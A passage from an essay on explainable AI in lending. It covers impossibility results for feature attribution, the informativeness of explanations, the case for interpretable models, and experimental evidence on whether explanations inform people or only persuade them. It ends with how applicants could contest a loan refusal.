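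Even a single method may have to rank inputs differently if the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the same inputs differently. Suppose one model relies mainly on income, and an equally accurate one relies mainly on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both must be false of one of them, unless it leaves the order of income and savings open.

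In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose robustness as a substitute for comparison with a correct explanation, which is usually unavailable. First, each method must be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Then several methods with the same goal must agree on the case in question, and must not also agree where they ought to differ.

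The first stage matters because methods can agree for the wrong reason. LIME and SHAP both alter the input and observe the output. In the image experiment, they also altered the same patches of each picture, which may explain some of their agreement. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee truth, and treat robustness as necessary but not sufficient. Their formal condition for individual cases compares only inputs and outputs, so giving models A and B the same attribution would not violate it, and only the condition for whole models could count this as a fault.

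### What nobody can infer from an attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the example of models A and B is not an unlucky exception. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Second, if a model merely adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

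Suppose an applicant uses such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example that a higher balance would raise her score or that it would lower it. We can judge her method by how often it detects each hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the model could be any function from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, the method's two guaranteed rates can't add up to more than 100%, the same total as a coin toss.

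The proof works because these attributions depend on the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. Whatever the model does near the applicant, one can adjust it elsewhere to give her attribution any value. Two models can therefore give her identical attributions even if the score rises near her in one and falls in the other.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They tested whether attributions could predict the results. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a related method sometimes did much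 better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

All of these methods do recover a model's behaviour exactly if the model is linear. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes, but the extra $10,000 an applicant might need is not a small change.

### True but uninformative explanations

The theorem is about attributions, but the bank's letter is a counterfactual. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a condition that applies to both. The condition concerns what someone learns from an explanation beyond the decision itself.

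In their definition, the applicant starts with some background knowledge that limits which models the bank might be using, for instance to decision trees. She then learns her own score, which rules out every model that would have given her a different one. Finally, she receives the explanation, which may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of output patterns that the possible models could produce on a random sample of other cases. If every pattern is still possible, she has learned nothing about how the bank's model treats anyone else, or how it would treat her if her circumstances changed.

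Informativeness therefore differs from faithfulness. If the bank "explained" a score of 0.3 by stating that the score was 0.3, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but uninformative. An explanation that rules out some models is also uninformative if those models differ from the remaining ones only in ways that a sample would almost never reveal.

Günther and colleagues proved that four common types of explanation are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex, and identified assumptions that make them informative.

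| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general | The slope is limited and cannot change arbitrarily fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The depth of the tree has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule that covers the case, with the share of covered cases that get the same decision) | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
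| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth and continuous functions, if a closer one may exist | The depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

The reason is similar in each case. A deep tree can divide applicants into groups so small that it treats the case in the letter differently from all similar cases. The second bank's letter shows that the model approves one exact combination of age, income and balance, but a sufficiently complex model could approve or reject any other combination. If the applicant knew that the bank's tree used at most three yes-or-no questions per applicant, she could rule out many of these possibilities, because such a tree has at most eight outputs.

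A counterfactual is more useful if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because the applicant then knows that the model refuses every case closer to hers than the counterfactual is. But Günther and colleagues point out that the search procedures used in practice are not guaranteed to find the closest one.

Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. For anchors, the result for multiple explanations also requires that the rules do not overlap. A thousand letters would establish the decisions for a thousand applicants and for the thousand cases the bank recommended to them, but an arbitrarily complex model could still produce any decision for the next applicant.

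Under these results, an explanation counts only if it rules out models with certainty, which is a demanding standard. A real bank's model is trained and is unlikely to be as erratic as the theorems allow, so a thousand letters may well be good evidence of a pattern. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research. Their results also cover only tabular data, and many assume inputs that vary continuously. If a model can only distinguish a fixed grid of values, such as broad age and income bands, SHAP is informative as long as the data cover the whole grid.

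Models A and B are an example of such a grid, and they show that an informative explanation may still not be enough. The shares of 0.5 and 0.5 show that an applicant with neither input scores 0, and that losing the job would have the same effect as losing the savings. This rules out a model that uses only the job. However, the shares do not show how large the effect would be, and whether the applicant gets the loan depends on its size.

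A bank can meet the condition by disclosing more about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on the depth of its tree or the range within which its advice holds. Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards to include this kind of information.

### Checking by running the model

Anyone who can run the model can check many claims about it without an explanation method. For example, they can test whether an input matters by changing it at random within a chosen range and seeing whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct checks when no reliable explanation method is available.

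The number of runs this takes depends on how abruptly the model's output can change. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, five runs would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. For ten inputs that may act together, the auditor needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A computer can easily run a typical credit model 20,000 times, but it can't complete the number of runs needed for a hundred inputs.

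Running the model can also test the explanation software. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a programming error that reversed the sign of every LIME explanation in an experiment. The researchers caught it during development and added a permanent check, in which they run LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input. If the number LIME gives for that input is not positive, the software is wrong. A bank could run the same check before it sends out any letters.

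An applicant cannot do any of this, because she sees only her own decision and the explanation the bank chose to send. Providers can also deliberately produce misleading explanations. A check is therefore most useful when the person doing it has access to the model and is independent of the provider.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin goes further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and use inherently interpretable ones, which need no separate explanation that someone would have to check.

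Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader does not know which. This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate the whole model, but it does not apply to those that make a limited claim. "The model would approve you with a balance of $14,000" does not fully describe the model, but it can be entirely true. The problem with the second bank's letter is that little follows from it.

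Rudin also rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on well-prepared tables of meaningful inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data and correcting them.

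More recent evidence suggests that readable models are often less accurate than opaque ones, but only slightly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. It also cites a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input had an AUC of 0.900. AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

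That paper challenges Rudin in another way. It turns explanations into a predictor and measures how much less accurate this predictor is than the opaque model. The difference was small on its datasets, so a developer could keep the more accurate model and still learn most of what a readable one would have shown. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because explanations may capture a model well on average and still mislead a particular applicant. A developer who wants to know which inputs generally matter can accept that risk more easily than an applicant who is saving for two years because of one letter.

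Developers are also making interpretable models more accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched opaque models on some. This shows that the simpler models were less accurate than they could have been, and that improving on them did not always require an opaque model. It is less clear whether a loan applicant could read such a network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Those that explicitly search for very compact models took much longer to train, so making a model compact may require more computing time.

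Rudin's alternative is not available everywhere. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that large language models have become part of the infrastructure in many fields, where nobody could replace them with a decision tree. But a bank that scores applicants on age, income and balance can still choose an interpretable model. It can train both kinds on its own records, and if the opaque model's AUC is 0.017 higher, as in the comparison, it has to decide whether that gain is worth giving up a model that others can check.

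A readable model also makes it easier to check the data. Rudin notes that if clerks make a mistake in 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. With only two entries, about 2% would. A defendant who knows the three rules can also check whether the court has her age and record right.

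## Do explanations inform people or only persuade them?

Readers may learn nothing from an explanation even if it is true of the model and rules out some ways the model could behave. The charge that explainability is rhetoric therefore includes the hypothesis that explanations make readers more confident or compliant without improving their understanding or decisions. Researchers can test this by comparing people who receive an explanation with people who receive none or one without content.

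### Reasons without content

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York to let them go first. They gave some people no reason, others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and the rest an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

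| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 25 people. The paper had 1,514 citations, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The post raises the question of whether anyone has replicated the paper and cites a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In Folkes's first study, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people may pay more attention to content than the original result suggests.

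A refused loan matters more to an applicant than a short wait at a photocopier, so she may well read the letter explaining it critically. But a loan officer who must confirm or overrule two hundred recommendations a day has less reason to think about each one.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on empty explanations in software. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details it requested to work out the mother's calorie and nutrient needs, and they also saw how certain each recommendation was.

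On a five-point scale, the median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, although they had learned nothing about it. Nobody without explanations chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

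This only weakly supports the charge of rhetoric. The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically. The empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have influenced them more than the empty reason did.

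Bad explanations can also make people doubt a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of those shown plausible but unfaithful explanations of the AI's prediction followed the AI than of those shown no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people doing an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An explanation can thus raise or lower people's opinion of a system, whether or not the new opinion is more accurate.

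### What the measures capture

Experiments on explanations measure very different things, and only some of the measures could show that a system is explainable.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Could it show that a system is explainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate how clear or useful the explanation was | No, because an empty explanation can score well |
| Trust | People rate the system, or researchers count how often they follow its advice | No, unless researchers also record whether the advice was right |
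| Prediction of the model | People say what the model would do in new cases | Yes, for how the model behaves |
| Detection of errors | Researchers count the wrong outputs that people reject | Yes, if people do not reject correct outputs as often |
| Joint accuracy | Researchers count the correct decisions that people make with the system's help | Only indirectly |

Persuasion alone can raise joint accuracy, which looks like the most practical measure. Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision in 70% of cases and the model in 80%. An explanation that only convinced her to follow the model every time would raise her accuracy to 80%. She would understand no more than before and would accept all of the model's mistakes.

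Users' satisfaction is more useful for spotting poor explanations than for confirming good ones. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed a small group of legal experts explanations of credit decisions. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. If legal experts struggle with these explanations, many applicants probably will too.

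Researchers have mostly studied the less informative measures. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental papers published since 2000. Trust was one of the most cited outcomes. Many experiments found that explanations increased it, while some found no effect and a few found a decrease. Most experiments that measured acceptance of the AI's advice found that explanations increased it. Only a small portion measured how well people performed the task, and their results conflicted. Researchers often overlooked error detection. Many papers also used mock-ups instead of working AI systems.

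### Feeling informed and being informed

An experiment on loan refusals measured people's impressions and their knowledge separately. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation. The second saw the full scorecard of an interpretable model, and the third saw a SHAP chart for a small neural network. The fourth was told, in two counterfactuals, that the same network would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one repaid in under 12 months.

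Participants first rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two factual questions on each of three topics: which details had counted for or against them, how to change their application, and what the algorithm would do if other details were different. The table gives the average rating, followed by the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Topic | No explanation | Scorecard | SHAP | Counterfactual |
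|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | 4.06 / 1.06 | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.45 / 1.52 | 3.98 / 1.16 |
| Changing the application | 3.97 / 0.49 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.86 / 1.05 |
| Predicting other cases | 3.93 / 0.78 | 5.02 / 1.22 | 4.31 / 0.80 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

The SHAP group knew best which details had mattered. Its members also felt better able to change their application than people without an explanation, but were hardly better at it. The counterfactual group felt more able to predict other cases but was worse at it. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the loan's amount and duration and away from everything else. Even on those two details, the group averaged only about one correct answer out of two, although the counterfactuals contained both answers. Participants may have found it implausible that asking for more money would help.

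These results fit the rhetorical hypothesis for some combinations of explanation and topic, but not for the scorecard, which improved both ratings and test results on all three topics. A scorecard has an advantage in such a test because it lists the points for every possible answer. The list is also useful outside the test, because an applicant can use it to look up what would happen if her circumstances changed.

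### Accepting wrong advice

People may be able to predict a model and still miss its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that made identical predictions. The models displayed either few or many inputs, and only some participants could see how their model calculated its predictions. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information people had to process.

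A bank cannot assume that loan officers who pass a test of how the model works will also catch its errors. An officer can predict the model's output just by following its calculation, but to catch an error she has to notice that something about this applicant makes the calculation inappropriate. The effort of following the calculation may distract her from noticing this.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people working on three datasets with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is close to what the rhetorical hypothesis predicts, because the explanations changed what people did without helping them tell good advice from bad.

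*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found a similar pattern with newer interfaces, including one that let people question an assistant about the AI's advice. The explanation interfaces increased over-reliance, which the paper attributes partly to users' greater trust, their better understanding, and how useful they found the explanations. But participants who scored higher on an objective test of how the system used its inputs also made better decisions with it. These are correlations, so more capable participants may have done better at both.

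Other experiments found that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI. Reinhard and colleagues describe one in which counterfactual explanations reduced it among both experts and laypeople. In two others, the people who tended to rely too much on the AI were those who received no explanations. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always persuade people to trust the system.

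### Average effects and the role of feedback

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles in which people made classification decisions. People given both AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But they outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations would add less than one point.

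Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals of −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant. Haag excluded experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so the analysis provides little evidence on whether explanations help people understand models. But it is evidence against assuming that a loan officer will make noticeably better decisions because her screen shows explanations.

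Explanations may help more when people find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only ten included groups that learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions.

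| Groups with explanations | Joint performance compared with the better of person and AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. This is plausible, because someone who sees that the AI was wrong can look back at the explanation for a warning sign. But the evidence is tentative. Only 24 of the 172 results for groups with explanations also involved feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The negative figure compares the pair with the better partner alone, not with a pair that had no explanations, so it does not mean that explanations made people worse.

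If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is an unfavourable setting for explanations. An officer who approves a loan waits months or years to learn whether the applicant repays, and she gets no feedback on refusals. A bank could instead train its officers on past loans with known outcomes, although these would still exclude the applicants it refused.

Explanations can also teach people about their own abilities. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) paid domain experts to make predictions and let them delegate any task to an AI. Before the tasks, the researchers gave only some of the experts an explanation of the AI's overall logic, so they did not have to interpret a new explanation for every case. Those experts became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. Persuasion alone would not explain why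 they got better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

### Choosing explanations by how customers react

Companies can test several explanations on customers and keep the one that gets the best response. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argues that this favours explanations that hide unethical decisions. The study extended the loan experiment to 800 people. Half imagined being a woman the algorithm had refused because of her sex, and the other half received an ordinary refusal. An explanation that exposes discrimination should make people react more negatively to the sexist refusal than to the ordinary one. John-Mathews calls this effect the explanation's "denunciatory power".

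| Explanation | Critical comments: ordinary refusal | Critical comments: sexist refusal | Wish to contest: ordinary refusal | Wish to contest: sexist refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 35% | 51% | 39% | 55% |
| SHAP | 44% | 55% | 43% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | 39% | 38% | 20% | 37% |

People who received counterfactuals criticised the sexist decision no more than the ordinary one. Their wish to contest was higher for the sexist decision, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who faced the sexist refusal, 55% of those given no explanation made a critical comment, compared with 38% of those given a counterfactual. These results suggest that a bank that wanted fewer complaints would choose the counterfactual, even if nobody there intended to hide anything. The experiment did not test how banks choose explanations.

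The counterfactual's weakness is partly due to the design. It was worded the same way for both refusals because it mentioned only the loan's amount and duration, which an applicant can change. The only sign of sexism was gender's inclusion in the list of details the algorithm used. But leaving gender out of the counterfactual is realistic, since a bank advising applicants on how to get approved has little reason to mention details they cannot change.

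The result for the scorecard is less reliable. In the sexist version printed in the paper's appendix, the applicant's points add up to 243, above the 210 she needed. The stated total of 201 matches the non-sexist version and does not count gender. If participants saw this version, some may have objected to the arithmetic.

People with higher education were also better at spotting the problem. In that group, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the ordinary one. Among people without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. An average can therefore hide that an explanation fails a large group of the people it is meant for.

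John-Mathews proposes two remedies. Auditors could examine algorithms against a fixed standard without relying on customers' reactions, or developers could show simulated unethical decisions to many kinds of people and measure whether they notice the problem. The second method would test whether applicants, as well as loan officers, can detect errors. A bank could run this test before sending any letters, and high satisfaction scores would not improve its result.

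### Explanations designed to persuade

Some researchers want explanations to be more persuasive. Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, argue that an explanation should convey why an AI system is worth using as well as how it works. They draw on the idea from product design that a product is like an argument for using it. They sort ways of designing explanations by the three appeals of classical rhetoric: logos (reasoning), ethos (the credibility of the speaker, here the system and its developers) and pathos (the audience's emotions).

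Liu and colleagues, like Reijers in his defence of rhetoric, have a reasonable case. They cite a sales prediction tool with a reported accuracy of 90% that only 10% of the salespeople adopted. Experienced sellers disregarded it, while less experienced ones trusted it too much. A faithful explanation does not inform people who ignore it because it is tedious or irrelevant to their work. A clear layout and a familiar example may persuade them to read it, and then they can learn from it.

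But making an explanation more appealing can remove information. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows by 25% if the car ahead is less than 2.5 metres away and the road is 10% slippery. A friendlier explanation is that the car slows down if the distance is low and the road is slightly slippery. Passengers will probably prefer this, and it may be all they need, but an engineer who wants to predict what the car will do at three metres needs the numbers. A bank could make its letter friendlier by replacing "$14,000" with "a healthier balance", but then the applicant would not know how much to save.

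Persuasion is easiest to defend when it depends on facts that could have turned out differently. A bank can reasonably try to win an applicant's confidence by reporting how often independent reviewers overturned its refusals, because a high rate would make her less confident. The nutrition app's empty explanations fail this test, because "It was calculated by the algorithm" would be just as persuasive if the algorithm were terrible.

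It also matters whose interests the persuasion serves. The salespeople and their employer both gain if the salespeople use an accurate tool well. A bank gains if an applicant accepts a mistaken refusal without complaint, but she does not. Praising AI's speed and consistency also doesn't tell an applicant why the bank refused her.

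## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

One of the main reasons people demand explanations is to challenge decisions, and a bank that picks explanations to avoid complaints makes this harder. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases a moral right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to institutions and pursue them under the institutions' rules. People need to know how to qualify for a loan in future and to hold the bank to account for past mistakes. These needs are connected, because it makes little sense to save for two years to qualify if nobody will correct the bank when it misreads the balance. The right applies to powerful institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, and only if it is necessary and its burden is tolerable.

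Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence of wrongdoing, citing the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known that they had a case. Vredenburgh concludes that an institution should state both the rules it applied and the reasons for them, which is a demand for justification.

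An explanation of the general method can sometimes be enough to show that an individual decision was wrong. The Australian government once used a program that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have claimed too much welfare. It wrongly accused many seasonal workers, who earned a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show the mistake without learning anything more about their own notices.

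*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) denies that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. But even those who accept the right have to ask whether the explanations banks can produce would reveal a mistake.

### From explanation to intuition

An explanation describes what a model does, and someone has to compare that with what they know about the world. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, say that people usually rely on intuition to get from describing a model to evaluating it. A doctor, for example, knows intuitively that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. In another example, LIME showed that a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies relied on snow in the background. The mistake seems obvious because wolves live in snowy places. Yet Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing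 they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and that the story would have been just as convincing with huskies in the snow.

Selbst and Barocas are therefore wary of intuition. It works for patterns that are clearly sensible or clearly absurd, but machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody expected. If the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor could not easily have said whether that was an error. Selbst and Barocas also want developers to document the choices behind a model, such as whether a bank trained it to predict repayment or profit. A bank that predicts profit may refuse an applicant who is sure to repay because she would be unprofitable, and evidence of her reliability would not address that reason.

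In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider a case more favourable to intuition. They assume that the applicant's intuition is correct and ask what follows if an explanation conflicts with it.

### What makes a refusal wrong

Recourse and contestation are both ways of trying to get the loan, but only recourse assumes that the bank was right to refuse it. An applicant who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid the loan without any change in her circumstances, so the advice to save another $10,000 is no use to her. Selbst and Barocas similarly object that counterfactuals take the decision as given and shift responsibility for a bad outcome onto the person affected.

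To say what it means for the bank to be wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions, where 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal:

$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }p(x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The normatively correct decision, *d*\*, depends on the outcome the bank ultimately cares about, *y*, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. "Normatively" refers only to the bank's own principle, which others may criticise. The epistemically correct decision, *d*(*x*), is the best one available given her true details, *x*. It compares *p*(*x*), the real probability that someone with those details repays, with τ, the threshold the bank has chosen. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of that probability, *p̂*, and the details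 the bank has on file, *x̃*, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 90%, and 93% of people with the applicant's age, income and balance repay. The model estimates 85%, so the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically wrong, but it is normatively correct if she would have lost her job and defaulted. Conversely, if someone whose details all count against them would have won the lottery and repaid, refusing them is a normative mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

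Freiesleben and colleagues then arrange possible complaints in four levels, with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match whether she would repay | Overlooked evidence that overrules the decision |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true details warrant | Wrong data about her, or equally good models that disagree |
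| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Only the upper two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision to refuse her. Nearly every model is wrong about someone, so the bank could admit an error about a similar applicant and still stand by its decision about her.

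### Why the mistake may concern somebody else

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the records of 800 German loan applicants. The tree refused one applicant who had requested 1,344, but it would have approved the same person for 1,382. Intuitively, asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk. If so, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which. The lender could make the decisions consistent by refusing both requests.

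An artificial example from the same paper shows that the refusal itself may be correct. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repayment. The bank lends if its model estimates this probability to be above 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the score for scores below 0.5 and 2 minus twice the score for the rest, so it rises to 1 at a score of 0.5 and then falls. Two cases count as nearby if their scores differ by less than 0.1.

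| Score | Real probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

A bank's model refuses an applicant with a score of 0.20, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her at 0.26. She objects that applicants with such similar scores should get the same decision. She is right, but the error she has found is the approval at 0.26, and the bank should still refuse her.

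LIME proves even less. For someone with a score of 0.60, it shows that a higher score would lower the model's estimate. This is exactly true of the model, but it contradicts the correct intuition that higher scores mean safer borrowers, so some nearby estimates must be wrong, such as the 0.90 at a score of 0.55. The model still decides correctly about everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. With real models, we can't infer even that an estimate is inaccurate unless LIME fits the model closely enough.

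An Anchor is a rule that the model almost always follows for people similar to the applicant, such as refusing those who have little in their account and want a long loan. This may conflict with her belief that certain details, such as large savings, are sufficient for approval. If the two rules cover enough of the same cases, the model must decide some of those cases wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that Anchors do not establish an error about the applicant, but their counterexample concerns a person not covered by both rules. If a correct rule says that her own details are sufficient for approval, then her refusal is wrong, but this follows from the rule and her details without the Anchor. Such rules are also rare, since heavy debts can outweigh even a very high salary.

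Leonelli objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. In the artificial example, LIME matches the model perfectly, but a deeper difficulty remains. Whether the refusal is wrong depends on how the model's estimate compares with the real probability of repayment, and an explanation describes only the estimate. The applicant could know everything about the model and still not know whether the bank should have lent to her.

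### Evidence that counts against the refusal

The loan applicant needs evidence about herself or about how well the bank's conclusion is supported. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence, beginning with disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start. Suppose the bank repeated its procedure with other choices and obtained 100 models that all met its standard of accuracy, and 40 of them would approve her while 60 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 40 are. The procedure therefore gets her case wrong at least 40% of the time. In general, the error rate for a person is at least the share of models that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

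The 40% figure describes models drawn at random, not the chance that her refusal is wrong, since the bank's model may be one of those that are right. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the bank has no better grounds for trusting its own model than the others. If 90 of the 100 models would approve her, the bank has good reason to reverse the refusal. If 40 would, it has good reason to have a person look at her case, but hardly to reverse the refusal automatically. Even if all 100 models refused her, the refusal could be wrong, because models trained on the same records can share a mistake. The bank should draw the models without looking at her details, since anyone who keeps searching will probably find a model that supports their side.

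The simplest evidence that a decision was wrong is an error in the data behind it. If a bank refuses an applicant whose income a clerk typed as $5,000 instead of $50,000, she can produce her payslips and ask the bank to run the model again. If the corrected figure leads to approval, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To challenge the decision this way, she needs to see the details on file and have a way to test the correct ones. Seeing the details matters most when they come from another source, such as court records that belong to someone else with the same name.

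Such corrections have odd results when a bank's model is erratic. Suppose the second bank recorded a balance of $15,000 when the applicant had $14,000. Correcting the error would get her the loan because she had less money than the bank thought. The bank would have to approve her or concede that its model is unsound, and she would gain something either way.

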